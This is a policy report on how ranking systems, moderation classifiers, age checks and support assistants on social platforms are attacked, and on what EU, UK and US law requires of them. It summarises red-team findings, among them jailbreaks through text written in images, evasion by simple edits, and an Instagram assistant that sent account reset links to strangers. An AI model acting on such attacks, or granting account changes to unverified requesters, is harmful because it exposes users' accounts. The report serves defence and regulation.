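Deploying the assistant is worthwhile here even after counting the users' losses. Adding the safeguard would make everyone together $8 million better off, but the platform would lose $2 million by paying for it, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will leave it out.

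This reasoning fits expensive safeguards, such as having trained staff handle every difficult account recovery. It fits the Instagram breach less well, because skipping a comparison of two email addresses could not have saved Meta a noticeable amount of money. Rushing to launch the tool might still have made the mistake more likely.

The breach may also have been expensive for Meta. Its shares fell by more than 5% after the news, and Reuters, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, blamed the breach. For a company of Meta's size, that is tens of billions of dollars in market value. But investors were already worried about Meta's spending on AI, so nobody can say how much of the fall the breach caused. Most security failures cost a company far less, and some, such as fake likes on a video, rarely affect its share price.

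Incentives explain missing age checks better than inaccurate face scans do, because most platforms in the Australian test never asked for any proof of age. A platform that turns away a 14-year-old loses a user and the advertising revenue that user would bring, while the possible harm falls on the child and the family. A platform might plan to look for underage users later, from their behaviour, but that would let it keep them in the meantime.

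Companies sometimes accept a loss of users. Roblox introduced face checks for chat, which may have reduced its daily users. It may have found the checks worthwhile because it feared lawsuits or regulators, in which case it was responding to incentives too.

Fake accounts make a platform look bigger and busier, which gives it a reason to tolerate them, but advertisers want to reach real people and may leave if they doubt the numbers. X and Instagram have much the same business model, yet in the NATO centre's experiment X removed more than three times as much of the purchased engagement as Instagram did, so the business model alone cannot determine how much fake engagement a platform removes.

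### Cheap tricks and expensive attacks

Most academic attacks on models use gradients, which show how to change each value in an input to increase the model's error fastest. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use much simpler methods, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks. One co-author worked at Meta.

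They first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that attackers had used gradients to cause. They then examined the phishing detector that the NIST report also describes. In July 2022 alone, it could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the attackers who disguised their pages used tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The upper layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, helps mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system delays its responses, so a spammer may not know what caused a rejection. An attack that fools one model in a laboratory would still have to get past the whole system.

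Researchers have rarely tested systems as complicated as the ones platforms run. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of the 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none measured the cost of people's time. Most papers on attacks count queries instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first.

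Companies that copy the assumptions of academic work can end up defending against the wrong threats. Certified defences, for example, do not protect against cropped images, which a company with a limited budget should probably deal with first. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out many supposedly real-world attacks, and that it is often unclear who else would want to.

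The evidence that real attackers avoid gradients is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The detector sent analysts only the pages it was uncertain about, so they would never have seen a phishing page that an attacker had made it confidently accept. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has found concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it is about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally cannot query. Applying its conclusion to social media platforms is riskier because anyone with an account can test them by posting.

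Attackers can also search for weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The EvoHarmBench tests showed that language models make the same kind of search easy with text. Such searches are far more systematic than cropping a logo but require little skill, so the gap between academic and real attacks may be narrowing.

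Another reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that simple tricks work because companies have neglected basic security. Microsoft's experience partly supports this. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and perhaps reached the service's internal systems. Microsoft's testers found this flaw without having to fool a model, and the team running the service fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

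Other attacks that take little effort exploit the model itself. The same testers found that a model that usually refused a dangerous request in text often accepted it when it was written in a picture. Updating software would not have prevented this. An attack that takes little effort may be easy or very hard to prevent. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers rarely use more demanding methods because getting around most models' restrictions is still so easy. If companies stop the easy attacks, attackers may use the demanding methods more often.

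### Which explanation fits which failure

No single explanation covers all the failures, and some of the matches below are much better supported than others.

| Failure | Explanation that fits best | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts steer recommendations | Technical limit, plus uneven effort | Fake and genuine minorities can look alike, but some platforms remove far more than others |
| Coordinated blocks lower a rival's posts | Deliberate trade-off | Twitter defended the effect of blocks as a design decision |
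| Disguised posts pass moderation | Technical limit that attackers can exploit cheaply | Simple edits and rewording got past every model tested |
| Children open accounts without a check | Incentives | Platforms often never asked for proof |
| Grok posts links that advertisers may not use | Possibly organisation | X's rule for advertisements did not cover its own assistant's replies |
| Instagram's assistant sends reset links to strangers | Ordinary engineering failure | A comparison of two addresses would have stopped it |

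Even when a technical limit contributes to a failure, part of the failure is usually avoidable. Inverting an image's colours caused errors far more often in Amazon's image service than in Google's, so much of Amazon's weakness was avoidable. Similarly, no face scan can estimate age exactly near an age limit, but a platform can refuse repeated attempts.

The entry for Grok is the least certain. Separate teams may have handled advertisements and the assistant without comparing their rules, but nobody outside X knows. X may also have known about the gap and considered it unimportant until scammers began to use it.

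The Instagram breach is the case most easily mistaken for proof of a broader theory. A security expert quoted by Reuters called it a "foundational architecture failure" because the model could take privileged actions without privileged access controls. Meta says a bug let requests bypass such a control. If so, the breach alone does not prove negligence, because careful companies also release bugs. Better evidence would be a record of whether Meta tested the tool with an address that did not belong to the account, and how it responded to the result.

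## What existing law requires of platforms

In the invented example of the support assistant, a platform would lose $2 million by paying for a safeguard that protects its users. A 10% chance of a $30 million fine for omitting the safeguard would make it worth paying for. The European Union can impose far larger fines, but EU, UK and US laws rarely mention attacks on machine-learning models. Regulators therefore usually have to apply broader duties about risk, security or consumer protection.

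### Risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, among others.

Article 34 requires each of them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The platform must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health and to children. It must examine how its ranking system, moderation and advertising influence each risk. The assessment must also cover "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation", according to the final text that the Council of the European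 Union released before official publication.

The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but create no duties, give fake accounts and bots as examples of such manipulation. They also mention people who send abusive notices to silence others. A very large platform should therefore assess coordinated reports against a rival as well as purchased likes.

It is less clear whether Article 34 covers an attack on a support assistant. The words "intentional manipulation" are broad enough, but the risk also has to be systemic. The recitals suggest considering how many people a problem could affect and how hard it would be to undo. The Instagram breach affected a tiny share of users, yet the tool could have exposed any account without two-factor authentication. If the assistant counts as a feature with a critical impact, Meta had to assess it before launching it in the EU. The Commission can ask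 for that assessment, and platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform has identified. It gives examples, such as testing and adapting the ranking system, but sets no minimum standard. It does not specify how much of the purchased engagement X or Instagram should have removed in the NATO centre's experiment.

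Article 37 requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not, in the previous 12 months, have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a plan for carrying out the recommendations or explain why it will not.

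Auditors need a benchmark for judging platforms, and regulators have provided little so far. The Act requires the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to publish best practices every year. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) found that the Board's first report named no best practices and did not judge whether platforms complied. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD call for platforms to publish indicators that would let outsiders verify whether their election measures work. EFF, a US digital rights group, notes that TikTok's risk assessment spends eight pages on elections and civic discourse. That length doesn't rule out a good analysis, but without a benchmark nobody can say whether the measures described are sufficient.

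The Commission enforces these three articles. It can demand documents, inspect offices and make a company explain its algorithms. It can also order temporary measures during a case if it sees a risk of serious damage to users. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### DSA duties that also cover smaller platforms

Some duties also apply to platforms below the 45 million threshold, although the smallest companies are exempt from most of them. One is to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Platforms do not have to measure those rates on material altered to fool the classifier, so a model with a low published error rate can still accept a pornographic photograph with inverted colours.

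A platform must also give users a reason when it removes or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking the rules, and large and medium-sized platforms must let users complain about the decision. But if a post ranks lower because the ranking system predicts that viewers will block its author, the platform has not enforced a rule against the post, so the author may never receive an explanation. A developer complained in 2023 that victims of coordinated blocking had no recourse, and that may still be true.

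The Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded reports, and then to stop processing their reports for a time. This works against a single person who sends many false reports, but it works poorly when a large group sends them and each member submits only one.

### The election case against TikTok

On 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the Commission is examining whether TikTok properly managed the risk of coordinated manipulation or automated exploitation of its ranking system. It is also examining TikTok's policies on political advertisements and whether the company accounted for regional and linguistic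 differences between elections. Failures in these areas would breach Articles 34 and 35.

Article 34 covers foreseeable harm to elections as well as actual harm, whoever causes it, so the Commission does not have to prove that fake accounts changed the result or that Russia paid for them. The main question is whether TikTok had prepared for this kind of manipulation. TikTok does not answer it by saying that it found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for Călin Georgescu.

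The Commission is also better placed than outside researchers to find out how the fake comments affected TikTok's rankings. On 5 December 2024, it ordered TikTok to preserve relevant data, and it can request access to the algorithms. With the data and the algorithms, its experts could try to recalculate old rankings without the fake engagement. Nobody has said publicly whether they have done so.

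The DSA sets no deadline for a decision. In January 2026, the Commission said it was still collecting facts and reviewing evidence, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its reaction "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The article also reports that the proceedings the Commission opened after the 2024 elections had led TikTok to take measures to better detect and label political accounts.

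The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier discussed it with Romanian journalists. According to *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în ancheta Comisiei Europene* (Dima, 2026), he said that every later election in Europe now contributes evidence. The Romanian newspaper Gândul adds that the Commission was still sending TikTok requests for information. The investigation dates from December 2024, though some coverage of the briefing could give the impression that it is new. *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (Dumitrescu), for example, begins by saying that the Commission "has opened" an investigation.

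*România a cerut abia după primul tur al alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Lefterescu, 2026) described the investigation on 10 November, almost 23 months after the case began, and mentioned no decision. The article also reports that Romania asked to meet the large platforms only on 26 November 2024, two days after the first round of the presidential election. Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Austria had arranged their meetings before their elections. National regulators may call such meetings but do not have to.

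Evidence from later elections could show whether TikTok's defences have improved, but it also gives the Commission more to examine before it decides. Platforms do not yet have a ruling on how well a ranking system must resist fake accounts.

### Preliminary findings on repetitive videos and scam advertisements

On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok in a separate case, which it had opened on 19 February 2024. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), the findings concern repetitive recommendations. For example, someone who keeps watching videos about weight loss gets more and more of them. No attacker is involved, because the ranking system is responding to the user's own behaviour.

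The Commission considers TikTok's existing measures ineffective. It wants TikTok to rely more on preferences users state explicitly, stop using watch time as a recommendation signal and test its algorithm regularly, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes TikTok's reply, which called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate".

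These changes might also make manipulation harder, because strangers' fake likes would probably have less influence on a feed that depended mainly on what its user had asked to see. But the Commission has not given this as a reason for them, and regular tests for repetitive videos would not necessarily include a simulated attack.

Fake accounts play a larger part in a case against Meta. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had received billions of impressions in the EU (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports the Commission's view that Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in large volumes, often automatically.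 Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in all four of its annual assessments, but the Commission believes the company learned little from them.

Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes the scam advertisements Meta missed, so it cannot establish whether the company's detection was adequate.

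TikTok and Meta can both reply before the Commission makes a final decision. By December 2026, the Commission had fined only two companies under the DSA, X (€120 million) and the online shop Temu (€200 million), according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. The fine on X concerned its paid check marks, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data, and did not establish how much feed manipulation a platform may tolerate.

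### The AI Act and the ranking systems it left out

The EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidential data. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence what it learns next. This risk resembles the loop in which fake likes make a post more visible and it then gets real ones.

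National authorities enforce Article 15 and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the article covers only high-risk systems, which the Act mostly defines by listing purposes, such as choosing job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The list does not include moderation classifiers or customer-support assistants. It covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but a ranking system that outsiders manipulate during an election is not intended for that.

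It is less clear whether Article 15 covers systems that estimate age from face scans. The list includes systems that use biometric data, such as a face image, to sort people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics. Age could count as protected because EU law prohibits some age discrimination. However, a recital refers to the sensitive data listed in the EU's data protection law, which includes ethnic origin and health but not age. This makes it more likely that Article 15 does not cover face scans for age.

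In June 2023, the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a version of the AI Act that classified the systems very large social media platforms use to recommend users' posts as high-risk. Article 15 would have required Meta, TikTok and X to protect their ranking systems against poisoning. The final Act, adopted in 2024 after negotiations with the member states' governments, does not classify these systems as high-risk. This may be partly because AI systems built into very large platforms already fall under the DSA's rules on managing risk, according to one of the Act's recitals.

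Under Article 15, a regulator could have asked a platform what it had done about poisoning in particular, whereas under the DSA the regulator has to show that poisoning contributes to a systemic risk and that the platform's overall response to this risk was inadequate. Still, the phrase "where appropriate" would have left room for argument under Article 15 too, and the AI Act does not state how many fake accounts a ranking system must withstand.

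No platform would have to comply yet in any case. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, some of which companies use to run assistants. The developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing for systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety, and protect the models from theft and other security threats. A developer could test thoroughly for systemic risks without checking whether a support assistant would send someone's reset link to a stranger.

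### Security duties for networks and personal data

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, explicitly covers social networks of medium size or larger. They must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the computer systems they use, including access control and the handling of vulnerabilities. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. The company must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. Member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

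NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An assistant giving strangers access to accounts clearly fits this definition. Fake likes are a less clear case because, although they distort recommendations, the database correctly records that each account pressed the button. A regulator could argue that the likes are not authentic, but lawmakers wrote the directive mainly for break-ins and outages.

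NIS2 is a directive, so unlike the DSA, it takes effect mainly through national laws. Countries had until October 2024 to pass them. In May 2025, the Commission formally warned 19 countries that had not fully done so, including Ireland, where Meta, TikTok and X have their EU headquarters. Authorities supervise social networks less closely than power companies or hospitals, and mostly act only after they have evidence of a problem.

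The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, so it covers all four kinds of model when they use such data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the available technology and its cost, including regular tests of whether the security measures work. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the company must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Meta discovered the Instagram breach on 31 May 2026, so if it affected people in the EU, the deadline for notifying the authority would have been 3 June.

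Under the GDPR, fines for inadequate security can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for breaking the regulation's basic principles. In December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach in which attackers exploited a bug to take over about 29 million Facebook accounts. Of that, €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the design of the service. Showing that a bug caused a breach therefore does not exempt a company from the GDPR.

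In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. But in a claim for damages, the company has to prove that its security was appropriate. If European victims sued Meta over the Instagram breach, Meta would have to produce evidence about how it built and tested the tool. That evidence could also help settle whether the failure was a bug or prompt injection.

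The GDPR protects personal data, but many attacks on platform models do not expose any. An attacker can alter the colours of a banned photograph to get it past a classifier, or use fake accounts to push an advertisement into people's feeds, without gaining access to anyone's data.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a platform's servers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which it calls "products with digital elements". The Instagram app appears to qualify. Although the app is free, supplying free software can still be a commercial activity, for example when users must let the company process their personal data for advertising.

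It is harder to tell whether the models are part of the product, because they run on Meta's servers. The Act covers remote data processing if the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A recital gives the example of a mobile app that needs a service developed by the same manufacturer. The app cannot show a ranked feed without the ranking system, or answer a support request without the assistant, so the Act probably covers both. It is less clear whether the Act covers a moderation classifier, because the app could display posts without one.

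The same model might fall outside the Act when people reach it through a browser, because the recitals exclude websites that do not support the functions of a product. A platform that uses one ranking system for both its app and its website would still have to secure that system for the app.

Covered products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this requirement relevant. Companies that sell assistants would struggle to meet a strict reading, since every language model is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. The sensible way to comply would be to put authorisation checks around the assistant, so that an attacker who misleads it gains little. The Act also requires protection against unauthorised access, which the Instagram tool lacked.

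Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, so no court has tested this reading. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act applies to almost any service on which users can see one another's posts, if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK. Even a small forum has to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, including how its algorithms affect that risk, and then take proportionate measures to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use have further duties to protect them. Ofcom can fine providers up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, compared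 with the EU's maximum of 6%.

The Act contains no general duty to protect models from manipulation. Fake accounts that promote a legal political opinion matter mainly if they are part of an offence, such as foreign interference, which platforms must take particular care to prevent. A platform would then need reasonable grounds to infer that a foreign power was involved. This could be hard in a UK case similar to Romania's, where TikTok found the fake accounts but not the customer who paid for them. The DSA, by contrast, covers inauthentic use whoever is behind it.

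UK rules on age checks come closer to requiring resistance to attack. In its guidance, Ofcom expects the checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and tells services to take steps against workarounds that children can easily use. Using a video game character to pass a face scan in thirty seconds seems to be such a workaround, but a custom-built deepfake might not count unless someone turns it into a simple app.

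The UK kept the GDPR's security and breach rules after leaving the EU. A company that breaks them can be fined up to £8.7 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the GDPR's basic principles, the limits are £17.5 million or 4%. The UK's 2018 regulations on network security cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, but not social networks.

### The FTC and state breach laws in the United States

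No US federal law requires platforms to do risk assessments like the DSA's. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises strong account security but doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers.

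A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Leaving out the safeguard in the invented example would probably be unfair if users could not reasonably have protected themselves, because the safeguard would have cost far less than the losses it would have prevented. Meta could argue that Instagram users could have protected themselves by turning on two-factor authentication. The FTC could reply that few people would expect a company's own support tool to send their reset link to a stranger.

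The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order, and then each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. The order also has to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

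Meta and X are both under such orders. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty in 2019 and had to maintain a security programme that also covers Instagram. Twitter's first order followed a 2009 incident in which an intruder guessed an employee's password, reset users' passwords and posted from Barack Obama's account. Twitter broke that order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for account security, and paid $150 million in 2022 for doing so.

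Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also prohibited people from selling fake followers and views, or buying them to exaggerate their influence for commercial purposes, if they know or should know that the followers or views are fake. The rule does not require platforms to detect fake accounts or ignore their likes.

Since May 2026, another federal law, the Take It Down Act, has given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, and hash matching is the obvious way to do this. A cropped copy is arguably not identical, so a platform might comply even if its hash matching misses copies with simple edits. The deadline could also help someone silence a rival with false requests, because platforms have little time to check them and the law protects platforms that remove content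 in good faith.

All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain data breaches. Maine gives companies 30 days after they discover a breach and identify its scope. Meta planned to notify users 19 days after discovering the Instagram breach. Maine's maximum fine is $500 per violation and $2,500 a day, which is trivial for a company like Meta. California gives companies a stronger financial reason to prevent breaches. Residents can sue for roughly $100 to $800 each if inadequate security exposes certain data, including an email address with a password that gives access to an account. It is uncertain whether this covers a breach in which the thief sets a new password without ever learning the old one.

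### Which models each law reaches

The AI Act has the clearest requirement to resist poisoning and evasion, but it probably covers none of the main models that platforms run. The entries for NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act depend on interpretations that no court has confirmed.

| Law | Models it reaches | Does it require resistance to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 37 | Any model on a very large platform that affects a systemic risk | Yes, in general terms, with no minimum standard |
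| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems only; possibly age estimation, but not ranking systems | Yes, explicitly, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Some language models behind assistants | Adversarial testing for systemic risks, plus protection of the model itself |
| NIS2 | The computer systems that run all four kinds of model | Yes for break-ins; unclear for fake likes and disguised posts |
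| GDPR | Any model that handles personal data | Yes, to protect the data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably ranking systems and assistants that an app needs; moderation classifiers are less certain | Yes, mostly from December 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ranking systems, moderation classifiers and age checks | Explicitly only for age checks, through Ofcom's guidance |
| FTC's powers (US) | Any model whose failure injures or deceives consumers | Case by case, unless an order already applies |
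| Take It Down Act (US) | Tools that find copies of reported intimate images | No |
| State breach laws (US) | Any model whose failure exposes certain personal data | Mostly no; they require notification, though some states also require reasonable security |

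## What further rules could require, and whether they would work

A general duty to manage risk leaves a platform and its regulator to argue over how much protection is enough. More specific rules could settle part of that argument in advance. Researchers, standards bodies and governments have suggested versions of six duties. A platform would have to

- test its models against realistic attacks before release,
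- put authorisation checks outside any model that can change an account,
- report vulnerabilities and incidents publicly,
- give outside testers access and legal protection,
- pay for independent audits, and
- show that a system is secure enough before deploying it.

Most of the suggestions are too vague to enforce as written. The precise wordings below, including their thresholds, are the author's own illustrations.

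### Required processes and required results

A rule can require a process or a result. A company can comply with the rule "test the support assistant before launch" by running the test, even if it ignores what the test finds. If the rule is "the assistant must never cause a reset link to go to an address that is not on the account", the company can choose its own method, but it breaks the rule if even one link goes to such an address.

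An inspector can use documents to check whether a company followed a required process, but the company may then concentrate on producing documents. A required result is harder to fake, though the requirement is fair only if companies can achieve the result and somebody can measure it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) mixes the two. ETSI, one of the bodies that write official European standards, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too. The standard defines an AI system broadly enough to cover all four kinds of model that platforms run. Most of its wording matches the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

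A company can ignore both documents without breaking the law. The UK code uses "shall" to mark requirements, but the code itself is voluntary. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition of the standard, lists no related EU directive or regulation. The British government promised in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the code to match ETSI's standard. techUK, a trade association, wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (January 2026) that it expected the update soon, but the government's page still listed none in May.

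These are some of the standard's main requirements:

| Requirement | Process or result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems withstand adversarial attacks | Result | How strong an attack |
| Developers test every system they release | Process | What counts as passing |
| An AI system gets only the permissions it needs on other systems | Result | Whether it may use them for anyone who asks |
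| Companies check and clean data, and repeat this when a model learns from users | Process | How much false data may remain |
| Companies publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Process | Whether they must fix or publish what people report |

Other useful measures are only recommendations. They include hiring independent testers, searching logs for signs of poisoning, and making sure the company can restore an earlier, clean version of a model.

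The standard also lets a company choose its safeguards by weighing their cost against its "corporate risk tolerance". That is a poor test when other people bear the risk. In the invented example of the support assistant, a company that considered only its own losses could leave out the safeguard and still follow this part of the standard.

### Attack tests with a stated budget

A rule that a model must withstand attacks is enforceable only if it specifies the kind of attacker. Makers of safes have long faced the same problem. The US rating TL-15, for example, means only that testers with common tools failed to open the safe's door in 15 minutes of work.

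ETSI and the UK government both want companies to test models before release, but neither says how much effort testers should put in. Further rules could require testers to estimate what attacks would cost, which Apruzzese and colleagues found research papers rarely do.

A rule for a moderation classifier might give testers €1,000, four weeks and 1,000 queries per post. They would start with 500 prohibited posts that the classifier catches. The classifier would pass if testers got no more than 10% of these past it in a form readers still understood, and if it flagged no more than 0.1% of ordinary harmless posts. Without the second condition, a company could pass by flagging almost everything. With 500 posts, a result of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for a regulator to use.

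Current models would probably fail a 10% limit on successful attacks, since image noise and automated rewriting succeeded far more often than that in the moderation studies. A regulator could start with a looser limit and tighten it as defences improve, but it might find that for some kinds of text the success rate never falls to 10%.

For a ranking system, the testers could spend the €1,000 on fake accounts. At the prices the NATO centre found for ready-made accounts, that would buy about 125,000 on Instagram, 77,000 on X or 14,000 on TikTok. Limiting the testers' spending rather than their number of accounts would therefore reward platforms that make fake accounts expensive. The platform could pass if the fake engagement raised the test posts' average views by no more than 10%. Views vary greatly between posts, so the testers would need many posts, or the platform would have to calculate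 each post's ranking with and without the fake engagement.

Testing works less well for a support assistant, because even a rare failure can matter. An assistant that grants one false request in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent test requests without a mistake. Real attackers would succeed more often than that, because they would reuse whatever wording worked.

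### Authorisation checks for account changes

Ordinary software can provide protections that such a test cannot guarantee. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and OpenAI tells companies to verify whom an agent is acting for.

An enforceable rule would cover every request to change a password, email address, phone number or two-factor setting. The function that makes the change would have to block it unless separate software had confirmed that the requester controls a device or contact address already linked to the account. For people who have lost access to all of these, a trained employee could decide after a waiting period, with a warning sent to the old address. The company would also have to automatically test every route to that function. The rule would allow no failures, because checking whether two addresses match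 involves no statistical judgement.

ETSI's rule on permissions is weaker. Meta's assistant needed permission to start a password reset, since that was one of its purposes. Meta could therefore have followed the rule while the assistant sent reset links to strangers.

Regulators could base a short list of such required results on the idea of "unforgivable vulnerabilities", flaws whose fixes are, for example, cheap and well documented. The NCSC urged software vendors to eliminate them the day before the UK published its code, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*. The list would prohibit sending a reset link to an unverified address, and might prohibit letting a child repeat the same face scan until it succeeds. Counting engagement from accounts the platform has already deleted is a harder case, because removing that engagement's influence may mean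 retraining the ranking system.

### Reporting flaws and incidents

Under ETSI's standard, a company must publish a policy explaining how to report vulnerabilities, but it does not have to publish the vulnerabilities themselves. It must also warn users about threats that developers cannot resolve. Instagram could usefully have warned users that strangers might be able to mislead the support assistant and that two-factor authentication would protect their accounts.

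The British government has considered going further. On 12 October 2026, it announced several measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*. One was to look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced*. A week later, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow.

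Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the October announcement for placing no obligation on AI developers. She warned that the reporting requirement might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. A rule with that scope would probably not cover the Instagram breach. Reports to the government would not necessarily become public.

A reporting rule could require a platform to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering that outsiders had used a model to take over accounts, or that a network of more than 10,000 fake accounts had promoted political posts. Within 90 days, the platform would publish what happened, how many people it affected, how long it lasted and whether the weakness remained, but not the steps needed to repeat the attack.

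Such a rule should define a vulnerability broadly, as any method that lets outsiders cause a specified harm, whether or not the software works as designed. Twitter disputed the entry about coordinated blocks, arguing that the effect was a design decision. If companies had to report only bugs, they could use that argument to leave out most abuse of ranking systems.

### Access and protection for outside testers

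Testing a platform from outside often means breaking its terms of use. The NATO centre had to register fake accounts and buy fake likes. Platforms have acted against researchers before. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, and in 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the lawsuit in 2024, but smaller groups may not be able to afford a defence.

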